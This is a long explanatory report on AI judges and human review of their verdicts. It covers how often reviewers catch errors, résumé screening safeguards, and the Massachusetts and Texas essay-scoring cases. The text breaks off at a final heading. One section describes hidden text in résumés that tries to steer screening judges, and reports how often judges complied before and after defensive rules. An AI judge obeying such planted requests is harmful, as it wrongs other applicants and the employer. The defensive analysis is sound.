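Some of the people who reported an error were probably guessing. If 15.5% would have reported one whatever they read, only about 28% of the others noticed the missing step ((39.4 − 15.5) ÷ (100 − 15.5)). Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the models' ordinary reasoning. People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. Reviewers at work may well do worse than these participants, because nobody asks them about errors after each verdict.

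In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. Their accuracy was 29% higher with a model's explanations than without, and their confidence was 25% higher. But if the model is usually right, average accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of its errors.

Explaining a judge's general policy may have a similar effect. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) presents a method for summarising a judge's behaviour as a short set of rules. Users found the summaries significantly more useful than those from an earlier method, but understood the judge only marginally better.

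The reasons can also mislead a second model that reviews them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judged answers about images. Adding a plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points.

### When people and a judge do better together

People can improve on an AI judge if their mistakes differ from its mistakes and there is some way to tell which answer to trust. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided groups were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have reached 78.0%.

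Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, achieved part of this gain at Google DeepMind when checking 1,918 sentences from chatbot responses for factual accuracy. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

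They then tried several ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Three of the conditions show why the form of help matters:

| What each rater saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

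Showing reviewers evidence without the AI's verdict helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, the reviewers and the AI together reached 91.3% accuracy, making about 70 fewer errors across the 1,918 sentences than the AI alone.

This result may not carry over to other tasks. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the gain. Shi and colleagues set their rules on separate items and tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of help. On average, the combined verdicts were 0.3 points less accurate than those of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

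The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, the accuracy of individual raters working unaided had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On low-confidence sentences, evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Organisations should therefore retest their review process as staff gain experience.

### Why the override rate is hard to interpret

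The override rate is the share of verdicts that reviewers overturn. Organisations can easily count it, and Green notes that some European guidance treats very rare disagreement as a sign that the machine is really deciding. But the rate combines three quantities:

override rate = judge's error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − judge's error rate) × share of correct verdicts overturned

A low rate can mean that the judge makes few errors or that reviewers miss most of them. These invented figures are for 1,000 verdicts:

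| | Wrong verdicts | Caught | Correct verdicts overturned | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Poor judge, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 15 | 5 | 2% | 90 |
| Good judge, reviewers who overrule too readily | 20 | 10 | 190 | 20% | 200 |

The first two organisations report the same override rate, but one is left with more than 20 times as many errors as the other. The third does the most damage despite looking the most vigilant. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment and the court judges in Green's review also overrode often without making the results fairer. Setting a minimum override rate would only encourage reviewers to overturn correct verdicts.

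### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To find out how many errors reviewers catch, an organisation can put verdicts it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' normal queue. If they catch 60 of 100 planted errors, about 40% of similar real errors get through, though with a sample of that size the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. The careful reviewers in the table above would catch about 90 of the 100, and the inattentive ones about 15.

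Auditors can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the same reviewers overturn 30 real errors in a month. If they catch 60% of real errors, there were about 50, and about 20 got through.

A reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error, so someone also has to re-examine a sample of the overturned verdicts to see how many had been correct. Park and colleagues checked for this in their experiment by measuring the false-alarm rate, which was 15.5%, but they tested people in a survey rather than a working queue.

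The planted errors must resemble the real ones. On Park and colleagues' figures, reviewers would catch 58% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of missing steps, contradictions and invented details. They would catch only 48% of the real errors if 70% of those were missing steps and the rest were split evenly between contradictions and invented details. The judge's own past mistakes make realistic test cases, but an organisation can use only the ones somebody noticed. Those are probably easier to spot than the others, so the test will tend to overstate how many mistakes reviewers catch.

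Planted errors should be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. When the verdicts concern people, the organisation should use invented files or closed cases, and remove them before any decision takes effect.

Experience alone doesn't seem to teach people when to distrust a system. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. This is a reason to measure what share of a judge's mistakes reviewers catch, instead of assuming that experienced reviewers are good at catching them.

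### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Having reviewers grade before they see the judge's verdict** has the best support. Green doubts that design changes can fully fix human oversight, but calls this one promising and cites experiments in which it improved people's use of algorithms. The studies by Schroeder and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues show the harm that seeing the AI's answer first can do, though neither had people grade first and then look. The system should save the first grade permanently so that nobody can revise it after reading the judge's explanation.

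The main objection is that unaided human grading of long answers is also unreliable. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that people who have to give a long response a single score will overlook information and interpret the rubric differently from one another. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), two human graders of 570 computer vision exams differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), agreement between human graders of workplace documents was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

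When a person grades without seeing the judge's grade and the two differ, the person may be the one who is wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, but the reverse was true on 15.5%, so always siding with the people would have lowered accuracy. A disagreement is still a good reason for someone to take a second look.

**Grading one criterion at a time** might make blind grades more reliable. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* proposes that experts decide what information a good answer needs and a model then searches the answers for it. The idea is sensible, but most of the evidence for separating criteria comes from model judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the tendency of a general impression to affect all the scores.

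Splitting a task into parts won't help if the AI has already filled in the answers. Shi and colleagues tested a method that divides a task and leaves the uncertain parts to the person. On one set of questions, the AI had filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work.

Reviewers need **time and authority to overrule**, since they can't correct anything if they can't read the file or change the result, but these are not enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were completely free to choose and still discriminated. Workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quotation when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They still adopted most of the suggestions.

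Two reviewers working separately can catch more errors than one. If each misses 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 16%. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. An organisation can check how much their misses overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted errors. A majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% in Jain and colleagues' first round, where each sentence had between five and six ratings on average.

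Reviewers lose that independence if they all see the judge's verdict. All five of Schroeder and colleagues' workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted on screen. Someone who took their agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled. Reviewers may also consult an AI privately. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded responses for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

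Rotating reviewers has the weakest support. It might reduce fatigue, but none of these experiments tested it, and Jain and colleagues' raters became more accurate with practice. Replacing experienced reviewers could therefore reduce accuracy overall. Moving them between tasks during a shift would keep their experience, and planting errors throughout the day would test whether their attention falls.

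## Which design features limit the harm of a wrong verdict?

Reviewers miss many of a judge's errors, so designers also have to prevent errors before review and make them easy to reverse afterwards. A system needs more protection when a wrong verdict would do more harm.

### What to do when the judge is in doubt

Netflix drops a line that still fails after three retries. Kong and colleagues call this "a deliberate asymmetry", because a missing line only wastes an opportunity. More than 75% of lines pass within the retries, so the rule removes fewer than a quarter. The same rule would not protect job applicants, because rejection itself harms them.

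A system that wants to keep its expected costs low should reject an item only if

chance that it is bad × cost of a wrong pass > chance that it is good × cost of a wrong rejection

These invented costs show how the default reverses:

| | Cost of a wrong pass | Cost of a wrong rejection | Reject if the chance that it is bad exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | $20 in lost trust | $1 to do without it | 4.8% |
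| Job applicant | $50 for a wasted interview | $1,000 for a lost chance of a job | 95.2% |

Suppose the judge's evidence leaves a 30% chance that a description or an applicant is bad. Showing the description has an expected cost of $6, compared with $0.70 for dropping it, so the system should drop it. Interviewing the applicant has an expected cost of $15, compared with $700 for rejecting them, so the system should advance them to an interview.

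A human reviewer can also make the decision. If a reviewer costs $10 per file and is wrong 10% of the time, review is the cheapest option when the chance that the applicant is unsuitable is between about 76% and 98%. Below that range, the reviewer's mistakes would cost more than an unnecessary interview. Above it, the software could reject the applicant without review, but an employer can rarely justify such a high estimate. To show with 95% confidence that at least 98% of these rejections are right, the employer would need people to check about 150 of them without finding a mistake.

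Most of the $1,000 falls on the applicant. An employer that can easily find someone else might put its own loss at $20 and would then reject anyone with more than a 29% chance of being unsuitable. Employers therefore have little financial reason to choose the safer default unless somebody requires it.

The safe default also depends on the job. Passing an unfit airline pilot could lead to deaths, so doubt there should delay approval until a person has investigated. If an employer has only 40 interview places, passing every doubtful applicant takes places from others, so the safe default is to have a person read the file.

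Software that judges people also needs a default for technical failures. In the experiments by Rao and Callison-Burch, nine requests to one judge failed, and the software recorded three of them as "criterion not met". Three in about 5,000 hardly matters in a benchmark, but an applicant could be rejected for a job because a server timed out. The software should record failed requests as "no verdict" and try again.

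### A judge from another model family

Using a judge from a different model family than the model being judged is meant to limit self-preference. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models from 2024 in 9,312 comparisons. No judge assessed its own answers, but judges did assess answers from other models in their family, including larger or smaller ones. The study compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. For example, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the possible support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

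The evidence from questions with a known answer is more reassuring. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems keep track of company projects, replaced its GPT judge with a Claude judge, and the ranking of five systems stayed the same. The GPT judge gave Claude's answers a larger lead than the Claude judge did. *User as Code* (2026) also found stable rankings when Claude re-judged 7,700 answers that Gemini had judged. However, Gemini had written the answers for all seven systems, so a preference for its own text could have raised every score without changing the ranking.

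Re-judging a sample with a model from another family can cheaply show whether the choice of family matters. It won't reveal errors that the families share, and using more expensive models may not help. When Rao and Callison-Burch switched to higher-tier models from the same three companies, the new models still repeated 95% of one decision model's most confident errors.

It is also harder to keep the AI judge separate from the writing model when judging people. A company can use different models to write and judge its product descriptions, but applicants use every popular chatbot, so any judge will be related to some of the models that helped them write.

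### One judge for each criterion

Scoring each criterion in a separate request limits the halo effect, in which polished writing also raises a judge's scores for accuracy or experience. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that this halved the effect for the median of six low-cost judges, five of which improved. Trained human raters show halo effects too, and no judge in the study had a clearly larger one than the worse of the two human raters on the same essays.

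The main benefit of judging each criterion in a separate request is that mistakes are easier to find. Separate requests don't reliably make verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with judging the whole rubric at once in 27 combinations of judge and dataset. Accuracy was about the same in 16. Judging the whole rubric at once was significantly better in two and worse in two, and the other seven were inconclusive. For two of the judges, separate requests cost about 1.8 times as much.

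The rule that combines the scores can do more harm than the halo effect. If the judge for each criterion passes 95% of suitable people and the errors are independent, a rule that requires a pass on all three criteria passes only 86% of them (0.95³). With six criteria, it passes 74%. An employer should treat one failed criterion as a reason to read the file.

### Plain code for what code can check

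Software can check a date, a word count or a licence number without a language model. It gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run and is not affected by writing style. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* uses a language-model judge for only 2 of its 18 question types, so a biased judge could distort the results for only those two.

Code applies a bad rule as consistently as a good one. DoorDash's cut-off of 4.7 would still exclude a restaurant rated 4.69 if a program enforced it. Code also handles free text poorly, where "three years" and "since 2023" may mean the same thing. Asking job applicants for such facts in a form is safer than having a program search their résumés for them.

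### Quoting the passage behind a verdict

Requiring a judge to quote the passage it relied on lets reviewers check its evidence. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the file, which catches invented evidence of the kind *The Stability Trap* reports. A person still has to decide whether the passage supports the verdict. Quotations also can't prove that something is missing, so a verdict of "no relevant experience" needs a search of the whole file.

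A quotation doesn't show what caused the verdict, either. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found that the models' decisions often didn't match their stated reasons. Calculating the decision from the criterion scores, as suggested earlier for school grades, would prevent some of these mismatches.

### Removing data the criteria don't need

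Removing names, photographs and addresses before a case reaches an AI judge prevents those details from directly affecting the verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 papers, describes systems that remove sensitive details on an organisation's own computers before sending text to a larger online model. This also protects applicants' privacy.

How much removing names reduces bias depends on the judge. Gao and colleagues found that most of their models treated distinctively Black and White names differently, but Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias in their hiring audit, which also covered Indian surnames associated with caste. Removing names takes little effort, so an employer can do it before knowing which result applies to its own judge.

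The details left in an application can correlate with those removed, such as gender. Suppose a rubric rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than a year, and 20% of suitable women but only 5% of suitable men have such a gap. The judge will reject suitable women four times as often as suitable men even when gender is hidden, and only changing the criterion will fix this.

Removing too much information causes other mistakes. Deleting all dates to hide an applicant's age also hides how long they worked, so the software should replace employment dates with durations. The employer also needs demographic data to test for bias, and should keep it where auditors can use it but the AI judge can't.

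### Fixing the model and rubric versions

Updating the model can change who passes even if the rubric stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian practice essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. Two of the newer models were more lenient and three were harsher, one of them by 133 points. If a school made that switch between terms, its pupils' scores would fall sharply even if they wrote as well as before.

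In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found a worse failure on research proposals. After an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Choosing the top 30% at random would have changed 70%. The new model still wrote a specific reason for each proposal, so someone who read only the reasons might not have noticed the failure.

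Newer versions aren't reliably better, either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a robust gain in only one step between neighbouring models, from a very small model to a slightly larger one. An organisation should therefore test a new version on a fixed set of items before using it. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls and a different response to each result:

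| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores rise or fall together, but the order stays the same | Adjust the scores |
| Items change places more than they do on a repeat run | Rescore everything with the new version |
| Most items get the same score | Don't use the new version |

A small check can detect a change in an AI judge's harshness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rescoring 20 essays with both versions of the judge was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts in harshness, but detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays.

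Adjusting the scores doesn't make a judge safe to use alone. With the harshest low-cost judge and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed despite passing under the human scores. After an adjustment based on 100 human-scored essays, 10% still wrongly failed and another 16% wrongly passed.

Keeping the same model version can be difficult when another company runs the model. One provider withdrew a model partway through that study. Services that offer models from several suppliers may also switch suppliers without notice. According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), specifying only the model's name in such a service does not ensure that the same system responds each time. The paper also specifies the supplier and rejects responses from any other. An organisation can keep an open model on its own computers indefinitely, but it then has to pay for and maintain them.

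### Logs that allow someone to reconstruct a verdict

A useful log contains the text the judge received, the full prompt and rubric, the model version, supplier and settings, the raw reply, and any later change by a person. It also records how software turned the reply into a verdict. Yang and colleagues warn that without records of this step, nobody can tell whether a changed decision came from the judges' deliberation or from the software that read their answers.

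Auditors need the judge's stored reply to establish what it originally returned, because a repeat run may give a different verdict. When Rao and Callison-Burch resent identical requests, between 7% and 14% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. A repeat run can still suggest that a verdict was unstable.

These logs hold a lot of personal information. The organisation should restrict access to them and delete them once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

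### Text that tries to influence the judge

Applicants, pupils and companies whose products are being tested all have a reason to influence a judge through the text it reads. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés, around 1% of which contained hidden text aimed at the screening software. Staff may also try to influence the judge, for example by asking it to waive a requirement they have no authority to waive.

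The main protection is to treat a résumé's contents only as evidence, not as instructions. In the experiments by Roy and colleagues, clear separation and explicit permission rules cut the judges' compliance with requests inside résumés from about 96% to under 6%, and with requests from unauthorised staff from about 65% to 1%. The effect varied between models, and the rules were part of the prompt. The surrounding software should therefore check who is making a request and prevent the model from changing a record or granting an exception.

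If 1% of 10,000 résumés contained such requests and they worked as often as those in the experiment, about 96 would succeed without protection and fewer than 6 with it. If every suspicious résumé were rejected automatically, a detector that caught all 100 but also flagged 1% of the others would cause 99 applicants to be wrongly rejected. The judge should instead ignore the suspicious text, and a person should ask the applicant about it.

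Al Masoud and colleagues' survey supports several further protections:

- leaving the model under test out of the panel that judges it
- judging each pair of texts in both orders
- adding a separate check where people expect manipulation
- letting human experts review and correct the judge

The first two mainly address bias, which someone could exploit. The survey lists reliable detection of manipulation as an open problem and finds no standard way to test how secure a judge is.

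### Should the criteria be secret?

People who know the criteria can write to satisfy them, and the PReMISE audit showed that an answer can score highly while violating a criterion's purpose. Netflix keeps its criteria confidential without harming anyone whose work or prospects depend on them.

When an AI judge assesses people, keeping its criteria secret makes its mistakes harder to correct. An applicant who doesn't know what experience the employer required can't explain that they have it. Secrecy also tends to favour people who can pay a coach or who know someone inside the organisation.

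Disclosing a criterion does little harm when it describes a real qualification. Telling applicants that a job requires a nursing licence doesn't help anyone without one. If applicants can fake meeting a criterion just by knowing it, the criterion probably measures how an application is worded, and the employer should ask for better evidence. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria, their weights and the pass mark, but keep the exact prompt and test items private. Exam boards similarly publish marking criteria but not next year's questions.

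### A way to contest the verdict

An appeal works only if people know that software was involved and which criterion they failed. They also need to be able to add information, and the reviewer needs the authority to change the result. The reviewer should not have taken part in the original decision and should form a view before reading that decision, for the reasons given in the previous section.

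A successful appeal doesn't help a job applicant if the employer has already filled the job. Keeping a few places open until appeals close would inconvenience the employer much less than a wrong rejection would harm the applicant.

A successful appeal may also reveal a fault that affected other people. Unless the organisation uses its logs to find them and reassess their cases, only those who appealed will benefit.

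### A résumé screener from intake to appeal

Suppose a hospital receives 500 applications for eight jobs as laboratory technicians and can interview 40 people. It could combine these safeguards as follows:

| Stage | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Runs the judge on test files | Technicians agree the criteria, and a manager approves the rubric and model version |
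| Intake | Checks registration numbers and looks for text aimed at the judge | A recruiter resolves mismatches and suspicious text |
| Data removal | Removes names, photographs, addresses and birth dates | An auditor checks a sample for details that remain |
| Judging | Scores each criterion separately and quotes the evidence | Nothing |
| Sorting | Passes files that clearly meet every criterion | A recruiter decides on every other file |
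| Shortlist | Lists everyone who passed | Recruiters choose whom to interview |
| Notice | Sends each rejected applicant the criterion and the reason | A recruiter approves the reason |
| Appeal | Retrieves the log | A different recruiter decides |

If the software passes 150 files, recruiters have to read the other 350. At ten minutes each, that takes about 58 hours, compared with 83 hours to read all 500. The safer default therefore loses most of the time the judge could have saved. Recruiters should also read a random sample of the 150.

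Suppose an applicant registered under a former surname, and their résumé mentions a blood analyser only by its brand name. The registration check finds a different name, so the software sends the file to a recruiter, who confirms the registration. The judge for laboratory equipment then finds no passage that mentions a blood analyser and gives a low score. A recruiter reads the file, doesn't recognise the brand either, and rejects the application.

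The hospital notifies the applicant that it found no evidence of experience with a blood analyser. The applicant appeals and explains what the machine does. A second recruiter reads the file and the explanation without seeing the earlier decision, and offers the applicant one of two interview places the hospital had kept open. The hospital adds common brand names to the rubric, then searches the logs for other applicants who failed that criterion. A recruiter rereads their files before the hospital fills the jobs.

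## What happened when automated judges scored exams and decided disputes?

The hospital and its résumé screener are invented, but real organisations already use automated judges for decisions that matter to people. Massachusetts and Texas use them to score essays in state school tests, and the American Arbitration Association uses one to draft decisions in construction disputes. People check the judge's work in all three cases, at different points and with different powers.

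### Massachusetts: about 1,400 wrong scores

According to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), state officials first raised automated essay scoring with the board in May 2018 because it could get results to schools and families sooner. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes how essays on the state's tests, the MCAS, are now scored. In grades 3 to 8, a scoring engine gives every essay its first score, and trained people also score 10% of the essays. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the engine and one from a person.

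In mid-July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell saw that some pupils' preliminary scores didn't match their essays, and told the principal and the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

The state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also rechecked the spread of scores in randomly chosen batches. It had fixed the problem by early August, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Families usually get their full reports in the autumn, so most probably never saw a wrong score.

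The department said about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, were affected. The number of pupils affected is less clear. The department said it averaged one or two in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. It blamed a temporary "technical issue" and did not say what had failed.

### Why didn't the human sample find it first?

If people had scored a random 10% of the essays, their sample would have included about 140 of the 1,400 misscored ones. That is enough to reveal the problem, but only if someone looked for large gaps between the engine's scores and the human scores. Among 75,000 double-scored essays, 140 misscored ones would lower the overall agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. In a list sorted by the size of the gap, an essay with scores of 0 and 6 would have appeared near the top.

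But the 10% may not have been chosen at random. Rhode Island licenses the Massachusetts tests, and the engine doesn't score written mathematics answers or short reading answers, so people score both states' answers in a single pool. Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) describes a different use of human scorers. The engine attaches a confidence figure to each essay score, and people score the 10% of essays with the lowest confidence. Their score replaces the engine's, while the engine's score is final for the other 90%. The report gives no agreement figures for live essays because the design "yields no paired human–machine scores".

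That contradicts the Massachusetts department, which told Boston.com that people score 10% of essays to check for discrepancies. The technical report covers Rhode Island, so Massachusetts may have added its own check. Still, the Rhode Island account is more detailed and better explains why the error was missed, because under it a fault that produced wrong scores with ordinary confidence would never have reached a person.

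Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% of scores might not be enough for high-stakes results. If the 10% are the engine's lowest-confidence scores, raising the share to 20% would help less than using part of the existing 10% for a random sample.

The Rhode Island report describes another gap, which is that the software marks an essay as blank when it finds the field empty, without sending it to a person. Most other technical flags, such as a timeout or an unreadable character, do send the essay to a person. An essay lost on its way to the engine could therefore get no points without anyone reading it. This might explain a 0 that should have been a 6, but not the two essays that were off by only a point or two.

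The engine, Project Essay Grade, had passed its tests before scoring began. It shares its name with Ellis Page's 1966 program and now measures about 850 features of each essay, from word count to the smoothness of transitions. The target for each question was 2,000 human-scored answers from field tests, with about 15% held back for validation. To pass, the engine's chance-corrected agreement with people had to be at least 0.65 and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two people. It narrowly passed on one eighth-grade question, where its agreement with people was 0.797 and the agreement between two people was 0.891. One seventh-grade question in the list of scored essays has no validation result under its own number, which may be a clerical error.

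None of this could reveal a fault that arose during live scoring. The human scorers faced stricter checks at that stage. About 5% of the answers they scored had a known correct score but looked like any others, and scorers who did badly on them had their work voided. The report describes no such test of the engine while it was in use.

The teacher in Lowell succeeded because the school could see both the score and the essay. But from spring 2027, pupils in grades 3 to 5 will write shorter "extended responses" instead of essays, and a mix of people and software will score them. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education will still release essays written for published questions, but not individual pupils' extended responses, so an elementary teacher who suspects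 a wrong score will have no text to compare it with. The department promises there that people will check "a percentage" of responses but doesn't give the figure.

### Texas: how the engine learns and what people check

In December 2023, Texas began using an automated engine to score most written answers on its state tests, the STAAR. A redesign had multiplied the number of written answers, and officials estimated that having people score them all would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. How much human work the engine replaced is uncertain because news reports disagree. The Texas Tribune reported 6,000 scorers in 2023, while The Austin Chronicle put the number at about 15,000 and the reduction at almost 10,000.

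The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes meetings where Texas educators set the scoring standard. They choose sample answers that illustrate each score, agree on the scores and write down the reasons. People then score field-test answers by this standard, and the automated scoring engine is trained to predict their scores. Only people score the Spanish-language tests.

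*Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report from the Texas Education Agency, covers that spring's reading and writing tests. A few days after testing closed, the contractor retrained the automated scoring engine on answers from that year's pupils and rescored everything with the new version. This reduces the risk of scoring one year's answers using patterns learned from another year's. However, two human readers had agreed on most of the retraining answers, so the engine learned mainly from answers that were easier to score.

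An answer can reach a person in three ways:

- the software picks about 10% at random
- the engine's confidence is in the lowest 10%
- the answer has unusual features, such as many words missing from the training answers

Human scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score becomes final. Two people read every essay sent to human scorers, and if their scores differ by more than a point, an expert decides.

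Of 9,690,388 answers, 28.2% went to people for scoring. (The report also says the engine alone scored 72.2%, which brings the total to more than 100%.) The agency promises that people will score at least 25% of the answers on each test, but the combined share for the three questions on the tenth-grade test was 24.7%. Only the answers sent to people at random, about 9.6% of all answers, can be used to measure the engine's general accuracy.

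On that random sample, the engine matched people about as often as they matched each other:

| Exact agreement, random sample | Two people | Engine and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, average | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Essays, ideas (0 to 3 points) | 60% to 69% | 61% to 74% |
| Essays, language conventions (0 to 2 points) | 66% to 74% | 63% to 76% |

The ranges cover the eight grades, and each essay score comes from one reader or one model. Every question met the agency's criteria. Texas also compares the engine's scores with human scores separately by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether the pupil is still learning English.

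These figures leave out essays that the software automatically scores as zero: those of eight words or fewer, those that mostly copy the passage or the question, refusals such as "I don't know", and a few other types. No person scores them, even as part of the random sample. In the report, these categories add up to about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those by third graders. Most of these zeros are probably deserved, since a blank page or a copied passage shows little writing, but the agreement figures don't measure how many a person would have changed.

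### What the districts objected to

The first complaint was about the number of zeros. In the first machine-scored round, in late 2023, about eight in ten written answers on one high school English test got no points, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when people did all the scoring. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, argued that this contradicted the agency's claim that the engine mirrors human scoring. The agency replied that many pupils who sit the autumn test are retaking it after failing. The rise could come from harsher scoring, weaker pupils or both, and comparing the two rounds can't show which. To find out, people would have to rescore a random sample of the zeros.

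A group of districts sued the state education commissioner in 2024, partly over automated scoring. In July 2025 the court ruled against them, citing experts who had defended the scoring engine's reliability in detail. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, sits on a committee that advises Texas on its tests. He attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement.

By then districts had started asking for human rescores in bulk. A rescore costs $50, but the state waives the fee if the score changes, and a score can't go down. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives these results:

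| Tests sent for rescoring | Number | Share that went up |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas third graders, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, a small district in West Texas, 2025 | 79 | 37% |
| Whole state, 2025, with reviews still under way | about 21,600 | 28% |

At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 pupils gained points and seven went from failing to passing. Some avoided a remedial class, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. Higher scores also help schools, because Texas grades them from A to F, largely on these tests, and repeated failing grades can lead to a state takeover. After a review of tests from Arlington, 38 schools received higher scores in December 2025, and some rose from an F to a D.

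### Is a 35% success rate an error rate?

It isn't, because districts choose which tests to send, and they naturally choose those that look too low. The agency made this point to Alpine's superintendent.

The rule that scores can't fall also produces increases by chance. On the 2024 essays, the engine and the human readers gave the same total for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, 49% to 59% of the time. Their averages were almost equal, so each gave the higher score in about half of the disagreements. If people had rescored essays picked at random, roughly 20% to 25% would have gained at least a point for ideas alone. The statewide figure of 28%, from tests that districts chose, is therefore about what ordinary disagreement would produce. Chief Justice Scott Brister made a similar point in the court's opinion, writing that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily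 which one was 'right.'"

The agency's reassurance is no better. Its officials correctly stress that the changed scores are a tiny fraction of all tests (6,200 of more than 3 million, or about 0.2%), but nobody rescored the rest. By the calculation above, a fresh pair of human readers would raise hundreds of thousands of those scores and lower about as many.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. In Dallas, nearly 40% of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring rose by four or more points out of ten, and about 70% of those submitted statewide went up. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and people differed by two or more points on ideas in only about 7% of third-grade essays. The automatic zeros are one possible cause of the large gains. They were most common in third grade and fell outside that sample, and a pupil who moves from zero to an ordinary score gains several points.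 This is only a guess, since the 2024 figures come from a different test and no source links the two. The agency could check it by publishing the gains by original score.

The agency could also publish rescore results separately for answers first scored by humans and those first scored by machine. In its letter to Alpine, it said that districts had requested rescores of both kinds, and that the changes reflected the difficulty of judging writing rather than a fault of the engine. If scores rose equally often in both groups, that would be good evidence for the agency's view. The parts of the letter quoted in the newspaper don't include this breakdown.

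The fee affects who gets a second reading. Dallas paid $50 for each of the roughly 3,500 tests whose scores didn't change in 2025, or about $176,000. The high school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 themselves. A pupil who wrote the same essay in a district unwilling to pay would keep the lower score.

Texas used a fairer method in a later correction. In late summer 2026, about 27,200 pupils gained credit after content experts reviewed very short typed answers. In the agency's example, the correct answer was "first" and a pupil had typed "ferst". The Texas Tribune reported that the essay engine had scored none of these answers, so this wasn't a failure of automated essay scoring. The agency ran the review as part of its yearly checks, and pupils didn't have to ask or pay for it, whereas essay scores are reviewed only on request.

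### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

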